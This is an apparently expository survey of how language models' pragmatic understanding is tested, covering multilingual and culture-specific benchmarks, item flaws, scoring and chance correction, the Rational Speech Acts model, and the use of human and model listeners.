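Only 11 of the 57 papers in the survey by Ma and colleagues include languages other than English. Translating English tests could help fill this gap, but *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* shows that it is difficult. In one English item, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester", meaning that the girlfriend's behaviour isn't natural. The Slovene version replaces the remark with an expression about playing blind mice. In another item, a French mime has died and the doctor says "He went quietly". The Slovene word for "quietly" doesn't have both meanings of the English one, so the translators wrote a new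 joke about two clowns sacked on suspicion of theft, who left "without a circus", that is, without a fuss. Some of the English items had been translated from Korean, and the Slovene team had to consult other versions to find out what the speakers meant.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, avoided translation. Four native speakers wrote 578 items from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Many depend on customs that a dictionary won't explain:

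- A Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go. She is inviting them to stay for a meal.
- A Punjabi father says that once his daughter is married he will bathe in the Ganges. He is looking forward to the relief of having done his duty as a parent.
- A Hindi speaker answers an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try". She is politely declining.

All five models misread the first two. The multiple-choice items had four options, and the writers deliberately included literal distractors. When models answered wrongly, they chose the literal distractor 59.1% of the time, against the 33.3% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. This comparison overstates the pull of literal meaning if the other two wrong options were less believable. Trying the items on people would have shown whether they were, but Singh and colleagues report no human scores on these questions.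 The team also had only one native speaker per language, so the answer to a Tamil item depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Politeness may differ most of all between cultures. In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. Persian speakers call this ritual of offers and refusals taarof. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 role-play scenes about taarof. Custom requires it in 70% of them, and the other 30% are controls in which it would be out of place. When a boss pouring coffee offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. But when an employee has brought a special tea from home for everyone, refusing it could offend.

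| | Scenes that call for taarof | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| People who grew up with Persian as a heritage language | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five language models | 42% at best | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had never learned the custom of taarof. Prompting them in Persian instead of English raised their scores on the taarof scenes by 11 to 33 points, so some of them could handle it better than their English answers suggested. An evaluator should therefore test an assistant in the language its users write in. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

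### Faults that spoil items

Test items can contain wording that gives away the answer. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked models about the implied beliefs without showing them the context or the utterance, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" and "not all" item right. The belief in these items always had the form "not all", so the models could do well by always accepting it. Adding scenes in which the speaker plainly means "some, perhaps all" would stop this. Contexts written by a language model often contain another cue, an adverb such as "mockingly" or "sternly" that names the speaker's attitude. It is better to convey tone through facts that a bystander could observe.

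A model may have seen a published item and its answer during training. The Slovene team released answers for only 60 of the 300 items in their larger set, but they still suspect that models may recognise the English originals behind the translations. The safest protection is to write new items and keep them private. An evaluator can also change the context of a published item so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

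Scenarios written for a test can be contrived. Arai and Ren had GPT-4o write contexts that gave questions a particular intent, and paid people to do the same for some of those questions and intents. To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, one person wrote about a husband speaking to his wife after a failed home-cooked meal, while GPT-4o wrote about an adult child mocking a parent over a messy dining area. Other readers found GPT-4o's contexts more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human ones in 22%, but the human ones supported the intended reading better. Invented dialogue can also be too easy. In the study of withdrawn inferences, both people and models did worse on real telephone calls than on short dialogues, and the models' scores fell further.

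Some test items have a single keyed answer even though people disagree about them. Sravanthi and colleagues measured how well human answers matched their answer key, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.94 for sarcasm but only 0.35 for judging what a dialogue takes for granted. On the Slovene items that break the maxim of Manner, people chose the keyed answer only about two-thirds of the time. A model that loses points on such items may have chosen the same answer as a large minority of human readers.

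Dropping these items, as Arai and Ren did, makes the answer key reliable but removes the cases in which a real assistant would also be unsure. Some are worth keeping to test whether a model asks what the user meant. If three of five people think Marta wants her paragraph cut and two think she wants an opinion, the evaluator can let the model reply freely and check whether it asks her which she wants.

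## Scoring the answers and comparing models with people

Two evaluators can give the same items to the same model and report very different scores if they collect its answers differently, word the instructions differently or let it think for different lengths of time. Equal scores on two tests can also mean different things if one test offers two options and the other five, or if one human baseline (the score people get on the same items) comes from hundreds of people and the other from ten.

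### Reading probabilities or asking outright

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can test the model without asking it a question. After "The movie is good", the evaluator compares the probability of "The movie is not excellent" with that of "The movie is excellent". The other method is to ask the model whether it can conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent.

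*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the two methods on 60 pairs of words, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. People readily infer "not all" from "some" but are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity, and a model that interprets these sentences as people do should show it too.

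The results of the two methods were largely unrelated. Across six small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, their correlation was never above 0.27 and was sometimes negative. The models usually drew more implicatures when asked outright. When the Qwen2 models had to choose between the two sentences, several came close to a perfect score, but they drew the inference about equally often for all 60 pairs. People draw it more often for some pairs than for others, and the accuracy scores did not show this difference.

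Flaws in both methods could explain part of this. "The movie is not excellent" is one word longer than the sentence it is compared with, and every extra word tends to lower a sentence's probability, so the probability method may favour the shorter sentence. In the two-option format, Cho describes the implied sentence as always being option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would score 100%.

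Earlier studies had ways to avoid both problems. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compares texts that differ in a single word. For example, Esther invites Juan to a party, Juan replies that he has to work, and the text ends with either "which means no" or "which means yes". *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) numbers the options, compares the probabilities of the numbers, and shows each item with its options in five random orders.

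Companies often withhold these probabilities, and evaluators must then score the model's written answer instead. Ruis and colleagues had to do this for GPT-4, so their results table mixes two scoring methods.

### How wording and settings move a score

"Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he stopped it in some unusual way, perhaps with the handbrake, since otherwise the speaker would have said "Larry stopped the car". Linguists call this the M-heuristic: unusual wording points to an unusual situation. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports how Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, did on 188 items of this kind with three different prompts:

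| Prompt | Correct out of 188 |
|---|---|
| Plain question about what follows | 0 |
| Request to reason step by step | 41 |
| Prompt built around the heuristic | 188 |

With the plain question, the model answered every time that nothing followed either way. Strict logic gives the same answer, so the score of zero means the model kept to the literal meaning. The perfect score with the other prompt means it could apply the rule once the prompt pointed to it. Users won't supply such a prompt, so the plain question better predicts what they will experience.

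Small rewordings usually matter much less. Ruis and colleagues put their items into six templates, and the standard deviation across templates ranged from 0.3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding one worked example had a larger effect on a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere, raising its score from 60.2% to 72.8%. One example is unlikely to have taught the model to understand implicatures. Performance did not drop when the researchers put random answers in the examples, so the examples mainly showed the model what form an answer should take. A model can therefore score low simply because it didn't grasp the format.

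How much a model thinks also affects its answers. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, GPT-5 gave the "not all" reading of "some" 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, whereas switching thinking on in DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the rate by 8.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 21.2 points with yes-or-no answers and fell by 5.1 with three options, although the question also changed slightly. The length of the thinking can even reverse its effect. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 37 points more often after 128 tokens (word pieces) of thinking, but 22 points less often after 1,024. Thinking did help this model with inferences that depend on the situation, raising its accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. Evaluators should test with the thinking setting that customers will use, and report it.

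### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses will get half of the two-option items right but only a fifth of the five-option ones. To compare scores across formats, an evaluator can rescale them so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

The formula changes some comparisons in *PILAPS*, the test of English and Mandarin:

| English task | Options | Raw score | Corrected |
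|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether two sentences form a coherent story | 2 | 80.83% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, irony | 4 | 80.00% | 0.73 |
| Average of eight models, indirect yes-or-no replies | 2 | 70.44% | 0.41 |
| Average of eight models, finishing a joke | 5 | 61.25% | 0.52 |

DeepSeek's two raw scores are almost the same, but its irony score is much further from the score expected from guessing. The average model scores lower on the jokes than on the indirect replies, but correcting for guessing reverses that order.

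The formula assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. If two of the four options are so silly that nobody would choose them, the real chance level is 50%, and the corrected score for 80% is 0.60 rather than 0.73. Corrected scores can also be negative. If the literal option is always wrong on a four-option test, a model that understands the words well enough to always pick that option gets 0%, or −0.33 after correction, which is worse than guessing.

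### What the early tests found

Ruis and colleagues used a public collection of 718 short dialogues in which an indirect reply means yes or no, and set aside 600 of them for testing. Twenty people took part, with five answering each item, and they averaged 86.2%. The models fell into groups according to their training:

| Model or group | Score without examples | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 86.2% | 0.72 |
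| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 0.64 |
| text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model trained to follow varied instructions | 72.3% | 0.45 |
| Flan-T5, trained with one instruction for each whole dataset | 60.8% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3, trained only to predict text | 57.7% | 0.15 |

With five worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, level with the average person.

The researchers concluded that instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good replies, matters a great deal if the instructions are varied enough. OpenAI's models are weak evidence for this because the company kept its training methods secret. Cohere allowed a cleaner comparison by offering the same model with and without the tuning. Given five examples, the tuned version scored 75.4% and the untuned one 65.1%.

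Hu and colleagues used seven kinds of test item: white lies, indirect requests, irony, broken maxims, metaphor, jokes and coherence between sentences. Experts had written 20 to 40 items of each kind, and 374 people had answered them. Large models did well above chance and sometimes nearly as well as people, but they were weakest on jokes, irony and broken maxims. The strongest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When it was wrong, it usually chose the literal option over the other wrong ones, as people did, so it generally understood what the sentences said.

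### PILAPS and the state of play in November 2026

By late 2026, models had nearly mastered these items. The purpose-written part of PILAPS, by Jiani Cao, Anna Korhonen and Chen Cecilia Liu of the University of Cambridge, reuses most of the material from Hu and colleagues. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 100% on its English jokes, which leave out five puns that wouldn't translate.

PILAPS has 1,886 items, 943 in each language:

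- **Purpose-written items:** 165 per language, covering the seven kinds that Hu and colleagues tested.
- **Brief dialogue:** 718 indirect yes-or-no replies from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used.
- **Extended dialogue:** 60 new items on humour, irony and broken maxims, from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese.

For the first two parts, language models drafted Chinese versions with Chinese names and idioms, and people revised them.

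The researchers gave each of eight models the items in three wordings and averaged the results. Gemini-3.5-Flash did best, with 97.48% on purpose-written English items and 86.44% on English items from dialogue. Those two averages cover different kinds of item, though, so the fairer comparison uses only humour, irony and maxims, which appear in both the purpose-written and the extended parts:

| | English, purpose-written | English, extended | Chinese, purpose-written | Chinese, extended |
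|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 39.4% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
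| Native speakers | not tested | 76.7% | not tested | 82.5% |

Every model did worse on extended dialogue in both languages. The researchers suggest that longer exchanges require models to combine information from several turns and pick up unstated social cues. The new items may also just be harder. People didn't answer the purpose-written ones in this study, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped.

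Most of the models scored below native speakers on extended dialogue, which is easily misread as "models still lag behind people". The best model did not:

| Extended dialogue | English speakers | Gemini, English | Chinese speakers | Gemini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 66.0% | 78.3% | 66.5% | 85.0% |
| Irony | 85.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Maxims | 79.0% | 86.7% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

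This doesn't show that Gemini understands sitcoms better than people do. There are only 20 items of each kind, so Gemini's lead in English amounts to about two and a half items on humour, two on irony and one and a half on broken maxims. The human baseline comes from ten students per language, who were told to go with their first natural reading and not to overthink. For humour, the correct answer is also the punchline from the script. In one item, a man tells a friend who has just been through a break-up to look on the bright side, and the correct ending is that Comic-Con is only nine months away. Transcripts of the show are online, and although the researchers changed the names and shortened the scenes, they kept the wording of the lines, so a model may remember some of the jokes.

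The way a benchmark averages its tasks can also change which model scores higher. PILAPS gives all eleven tasks equal weight, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats the tiny Qwen3-4B in English by 81.2% to 58.4%. If every item counted equally, the 718 yes-or-no replies would dominate the score, and Qwen3-4B would lead by about 71% to 70%. Gemini scored 85.8% on those replies in English, close to the 86.2% that people averaged in the study by Ruis and colleagues and to what GPT-4 scored with worked examples in 2023. People disagree so much on this kind of test that it has little room left to separate strong models.

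### How often the mistakes are literal

On the purpose-written items, literal answers made up 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese, far above the one-third expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On extended dialogue the shares fell to 52% and 47%, and more of the errors came from options that merely echoed something in the scene.

People's errors on extended dialogue were less often literal than the models'. In English the difference was modest for irony (45% against 54%) and for maxims (60% against 65%). For irony in Chinese it was much larger (15% against 76%), but the 15% represents only three of the 20 errors the Chinese speakers made.

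The share of a model's errors that are literal also doesn't measure how often it misreads people. All of Gemini's errors on purpose-written English items were literal, but it made only six in 375 answers. Llama-3.2-3B made 158, of which about 69% were literal. The number of literal mistakes per hundred items is a better guide for choosing an assistant, because the share alone would make Gemini look worse.

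The researchers also tried two kinds of prompt that made the model write some reasoning before it answered. Asking about the speaker's thoughts and intentions lowered the literal share on purpose-written English items from 79% to 73% and raised accuracy by almost three points. Asking for general step-by-step reasoning raised the literal share slightly, to 80%. Some of the literal errors turned into other wrong readings, so a prompt can steer a model away from the literal meaning without leading it to the intended one.

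### Models made for one language, tested in another

The four models from Chinese developers and the four from American ones did about equally well in English, at 67.4% and 66.1%. In Chinese, the Chinese models scored 70.7% and the American ones 56.3%. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers left out any one of the models.

However, three of the four American models are versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the fourth, Gemini, lost less than a point in Chinese. The drop may therefore reflect how Meta trained one family, since only about 8% of Llama 3's training mixture was multilingual. Cao and colleagues make the same point, and treat country of origin as a description rather than a cause. Whatever the cause, Llama's trouble with Chinese was not apparent from its English scores.

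PILAPS has other limits. Its items are all multiple choice, its extended dialogue comes from a single show per language, and none of the eight models is from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models to keep it from interfering with their prompts. Since reasoning often helps with inferences that depend on context, these models might do better in normal use.

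### Where in training the ability appears

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions with good replies. In preference optimisation, it learns to produce the kind of reply that raters preferred when comparing two. Ruis and colleagues had found that base models of their day did little better than guessing, which suggested that pragmatic skill came from the later stages.

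Newer base models have overturned that. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, reran the yes-or-no test on base models without instruction tuning. The open model OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion, against 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3. More training text seems to help. In the paper's other test, Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model, trained on about nine times as much text as OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter one, narrowly beat it.

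The other test, ALTPRAG, has 1,300 items, each pairing two replies with similar content but different effects. For example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and both replies imply yes. One is that the speaker has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker was trying to do with one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanation out of ten against a reference that GPT-4o had written and three people had checked.

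Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, and models that had completed all three training stages mostly scored 8 or more. In head-to-head comparisons, fine-tuned versions beat their base models 61% to 74% of the time in five of six cases, but the fine-tuned version of the largest OLMo-2 won only 43%. Preference-optimised versions beat the fine-tuned versions in all six cases, winning 55% to 92% of comparisons.

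Part of this gain may come from writing better explanations rather than from understanding the speaker better. Preference optimisation trains models to write replies that raters prefer, and the rater here was another AI model, though its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem because it involves no writing, but the rerun covered only base models. In 2024, Sravanthi and colleagues found that tuning mattered less on their benchmark. It helped small models most, and large base models did about as well as their tuned versions.

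### What prompting with Grice's maxims adds

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told the model to reason accordingly. They tested six models on 520 questions from the materials that Hu and colleagues used, leaving out those on jokes and coherence. To find out whether the theory itself mattered, they also tried unrelated theories and invented ones, such as "Distance-Primacy" pragmatics, in which a listener takes anything said within 50 centimetres as a command.

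| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the answer only | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| A request to think step by step | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| A summary of Grice's theory | 94.0% | 87.7% |
| A summary of relevance theory | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| The name of Grice's theory only | 90.2% | 79.6% |
| The name of the invented distance theory only | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| A summary of the invented distance theory | 86.9% | 67.8% |
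| The name of graph theory, a branch of mathematics | 84.0% | 73.3% |

The summary of Grice's theory raised all six models' scores above those they got with either ordinary prompt, though by only 3.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from irony, where its score rose from 69% to 92%. Merely naming Grice helped no more than naming a theory that doesn't exist, so the name probably helps by hinting that the question is about how people interpret each other.

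The summary also included the claim that a mismatch between a speaker's words and the maxims means that the speaker intends something else, which is true of every item in this set. Without control items, we can't tell whether the prompt improves judgement or just makes models more likely to reject literal meanings. An assistant with this text in its standing instructions might interpret plain questions as complaints. The 520 questions are also probably about a hundred different items, each in five answer orders, so the results are less certain than they would be with 520 different items.

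Stronger models seem to need such help less. On the same five kinds of purpose-written item, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 98% in English with a plain prompt. Asking it to consider the speaker's intentions lowered its overall English score in PILAPS from 93.5% to 91.8%.

### What a high score justifies

A company might tell a customer that its assistant scored 97% on a test like the purpose-written part of PILAPS. If the items were new to the model, the customer can conclude that it recognises the intended meaning of a short English scene when that meaning is one of four or five options. If the assistant later misunderstands people, the customer can look at its instructions, its access to context or its habit of guessing when it should ask, because the cause is probably not an inability to grasp irony or indirect requests.

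The score is much weaker evidence that the assistant uses the situation as a person would. Hu and colleagues removed the story from their items and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy on irony fell sharply for both models and people, but it fell much less for metaphors and indirect requests, because a phrase such as "I am getting cold" is a familiar way to ask for something. They also shuffled the words of the stories, and the best models of the time still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A model can therefore get many items right from stock phrases and words that hint at the answer. Customers who care about context should ask for the score on items where the same remark means different things in different scenes.

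A high score also doesn't show what the assistant will say in reply. Choosing an interpretation from a list is easier than arriving at it alone, and Hu and colleagues warned against concluding from their results that models will behave pragmatically in real applications. Ruis and colleagues give an example of what a fixed set of options can miss. Esther asks Juan whether she can use his stapler, and he answers, "Here's the key to my office." A yes-or-no item would check only whether the model understands that she can use it. But Juan has also implied that the stapler is in his office and that the door is locked, and an assistant that missed either point would be of little help.

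## Testing how well an assistant words its own messages

Most tests of pragmatic competence are listener tests, in which the model reads what somebody said and picks what they meant. But an assistant also spends much of a conversation writing messages that a person has to understand. Suppose a user asks how to keep her changes on a page that has two "Save" buttons. "Press Save" is correct but doesn't tell her which one to press. To help her, the assistant has to notice that its words fit both buttons and add a detail that tells them apart.

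### The reference game

Researchers often study this skill with a reference game. As Fried and colleagues describe it, two players see the same set of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, and the listener has to pick it out. In one version the objects are three colour swatches, and "plain blue" can refer to different swatches depending on the other two.

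The evaluator doesn't need to write an answer key for the wording in this game, because any description that leads the listener to the target has worked. The game is also easy to adapt to an assistant's ordinary work. For example, an evaluator can give the assistant a screenshot of the page with two "Save" buttons, show its advice and the same screenshot to several people, and count how many click the right button. If a message doesn't point to anything, the evaluator can ask readers a question about it instead. If the assistant has told Anna that her colleague can't make Thursday, the evaluator can ask readers whether the meeting is cancelled or only postponed, and compare their answers with what the user meant.

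### The Rational Speech Acts model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned the reasoning behind this game into a mathematical model, now called the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. It has three parts, each built on the one before. Here, o stands for an object and w for a word.

1. The literal listener knows what words mean and nothing more. If w fits n(w) of the objects, this listener divides belief equally among them: L₀(o | w) = 1/n(w) if w fits o, and 0 if it doesn't.
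2. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object, and avoids costly ones: S(w | o) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(o | w) − C(w)]). C(w) is the cost of the word, for example its length. The sharpness α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. The sign ∝ means that the values still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.
3. The pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the object that would have made this speaker choose it: L₁(o | w) ∝ S(w | o) × P(o). P(o) is how likely the listener thought o was before hearing anything.

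In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The words take equal effort to say, the speaker's rationality parameter α is 1, and the listener initially considers each object equally likely.

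A literal listener who hears "blue" gives 50% to each blue object. "Circle" fits one object, so it gets 100% there. With equal costs and α at 1, the speaker's formula reduces to choosing words in proportion to these percentages. For the blue circle, "circle" (100%) is twice as good as "blue" (50%), so the speaker says "circle" two times in three. The full set of choices is:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
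|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the values in the first column. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half of the time, and one who meant the blue circle would say it a third of the time. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would more often have said "circle".

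The 60% depends on the model's settings. If α is 4, the speaker almost always picks the best word, and the listener gives the square a probability of 89%. Prior expectations can reverse the result. A listener who thought beforehand that the circle was twice as likely as the square would still favour the circle by 57% to 43% after hearing "blue". Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to three of Grice's maxims.

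### Whether people behave like the model

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom saw a single set of three objects. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and others on which object a speaker meant. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for words and 0.99 for objects.

The figure for listeners is less impressive than it looks because in many of the sets a word fitted only one object, and no theory is needed to predict that people will pick that object. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) calculated that reasoning about the speaker would single out an object in only about 17% of the original items. In their three new experiments, RSA predicted people's choices no better than a model of a literal listener who also had prior expectations. People chose informative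 words when speaking, but when listening they rarely took into account that the speaker would have done the same.

These were brief, artificial games, and people may reason harder when they know the speaker or care about the result. Still, the finding matters for judging an assistant's messages. An assistant that writes "the blue one" relies on the reader to make an inference that most people in these experiments didn't make, even though "the blue square" is just as short and requires no inference.

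Fried and colleagues point out two other limits of the model. It assumes that speakers choose from a fixed list of utterances, such as the four words above, whereas an assistant can write anything. Researchers have also mostly applied it to single turns, in which the listener can't ask "which one?". Language models can help with the first limit. Tsvilodub and colleagues had a language model propose descriptions of a target and check each against the other objects. If none singled out the target, the language model added detail to the best ones and tried again, for up to five rounds.

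RSA can also be used to evaluate language models. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) compared how Llama 3 8B and RSA rated the possible descriptions in 2,940 games with seven pieces of furniture each. The two rankings agreed to some extent, but the language model tended to favour full descriptions over the short ones that RSA preferred, and they found no clear evidence that it was a pragmatic speaker. The model is small and by now old. The comparison also can't show whether anyone would have misunderstood the model, since a listener can still find the right object from a longer description such as "the large grey chair facing forwards".

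### Scoring messages with human listeners

Fried and colleagues recommend scoring a speaker on success and efficiency, with people as listeners wherever possible. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, did both. Their speakers described an object in a photo, a computer voice read the description aloud, and three people clicked on the object they thought it described. A description succeeded if at least two clicked on the intended object.

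The basic speaker was Molmo, an open model that handles images and text. The researchers also trained some versions of it using a model listener that pointed at an object. They trained others using a model that predicted where a person would look as each word arrived, so that training could reward the words predicted to draw the person's eyes towards the target.

| Speaker | Success | Average words | Seconds to find the target |
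|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo without extra training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Trained on whether the model listener found the target | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Trained on whether the predicted gaze ever reached the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Trained on how far each word moved the predicted gaze | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

People did best on every measure. The human description of a man in one of the photos was "pink shirt", whereas Molmo's also included his short brown hair and which way he was looking. No trained version was best at everything.

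Wright and Suhr combine success and length into one number, the distance from human performance. Let A be the success rate and L the average length. The distance is

d = √( [(A_people − A) / (A_people − A_Molmo)]² + [(L − L_people) / (L_Molmo − L_people)]² ),

and any speaker that beats people on one of the two counts as level with them there. People score 0 and untrained Molmo scores √2, or 1.41. The speaker that used four words gets 0.99, and the one with 86.0% success gets 1.29, which is worse. An evaluator whose users mainly need to press the right button would choose the 86% speaker anyway. The formula treats closing the gap in length as equal in value to closing the gap in success, and that's a decision about users, so it is safer to report the two figures separately.

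Length is also a poor measure of how much a message tells the reader. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) compared image descriptions padded with empty phrases against descriptions of similar length with more detail, and the 30 people they asked preferred the detailed ones. The researchers also used a program that rates how well a text matches a picture to measure how well each description picked out its image from 5,000. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and slightly better at picking out the image. A 200-character limit also shortened them, but they picked out the image less well than the concise ones. An evaluator who finds an assistant long-winded should still check what the extra words add before marking it down, because a blind user, for example, may want details that aren't needed to identify the picture.

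### Whether a model can stand in for the listener

Human listeners are slow and expensive, so evaluators often replace them with a language model. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can be trusted, using the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from "hot" to "cold", one person wrote "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3.

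The researchers wrote 100 such problems and recruited 708 people. As listeners, the largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and in most model families the best model's guesses correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But a model's guesses tended to cluster on a few numbers where people's guesses spread over a range.

As speakers, models wrote clues either directly or after reasoning step by step, each with or without a version of RSA. With RSA, the model wrote 32 candidate clues and favoured those that would let a language model recover the number. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the true number for clues by Qwen3 32B, so lower is better.

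| Who guessed | Direct | Step by step | Direct with RSA | Step by step with RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 12.25 | 7.66 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 12.74 | 9.87 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 14.23 | 11.92 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

All three listeners put the four methods in the same order, so a model listener was good enough for choosing between versions of one system. It was much worse at measuring the size of an improvement. Adding RSA to the direct method cut the error by 47% with Qwen3 as listener, but by only 23% with people. Qwen3 also ranked its own best clues above the human ones, and Llama 3 rated them about equal, but people did clearly better with the human clues.

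One reason is that RSA selected clues that a language model would understand, and a language model then scored them. Qwen3 was also scoring its own clues. Fried and colleagues had advised making the listener as unlike the speaker as possible, and switching to Llama 3 helped but did not remove the problem. Some of the human advantage comes from the study's design, because several people wrote clues for each problem and Qiu and colleagues kept the one that other people had guessed from most accurately. The model's clues were therefore worse than the best of several human clues, but they might not have been worse than an average person's.

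Wright and Suhr's results are similar. The speaker that ranked first with a model listener, Qwen2.5-VL, ranked only fifth of nine with people. Some of the gaps between speakers were small, but an evaluator who relied on the model listener would have picked the wrong speaker.

### Judging a message and writing one

Evaluators also use language models as judges, which read a message and give a verdict on it. It is tempting to assume that a model that can tell good wording from bad will also write well. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested this by giving models the same items in both roles, in three settings:

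- False assumptions, in German. A user's question takes something untrue for granted, often about politics. The speaker answers freely and should reject the assumption. The judge learns what the false assumption is, reads an answer, and decides whether it accepted the assumption, rejected it or left the matter unclear.
- Choice between "the" and "a", or "both" and "all", also in German. "A sun" is odd because it suggests that there are several. The speaker fills a gap with one of two words, and the judge decides whether a finished sentence is appropriate.
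- Deduction, in English. The speaker supplies a colour that makes a conclusion follow from some statements, and the judge decides whether a given conclusion follows.

The study covered 14 models but tested only three of them on false assumptions. Each table cell gives the score for judging, followed by the score for producing. The scores for false assumptions come from one of two datasets.

| Model | False assumptions | "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | Deduction |
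|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% / 2% | 96% / 60% | 56% / 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% / 16% | 32% / 45% | 51% / 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78% / 84% | 92% / 67% | 47% / 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 99% / 97% | 41% / 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 82% / 100% | 5% / 32% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 86% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

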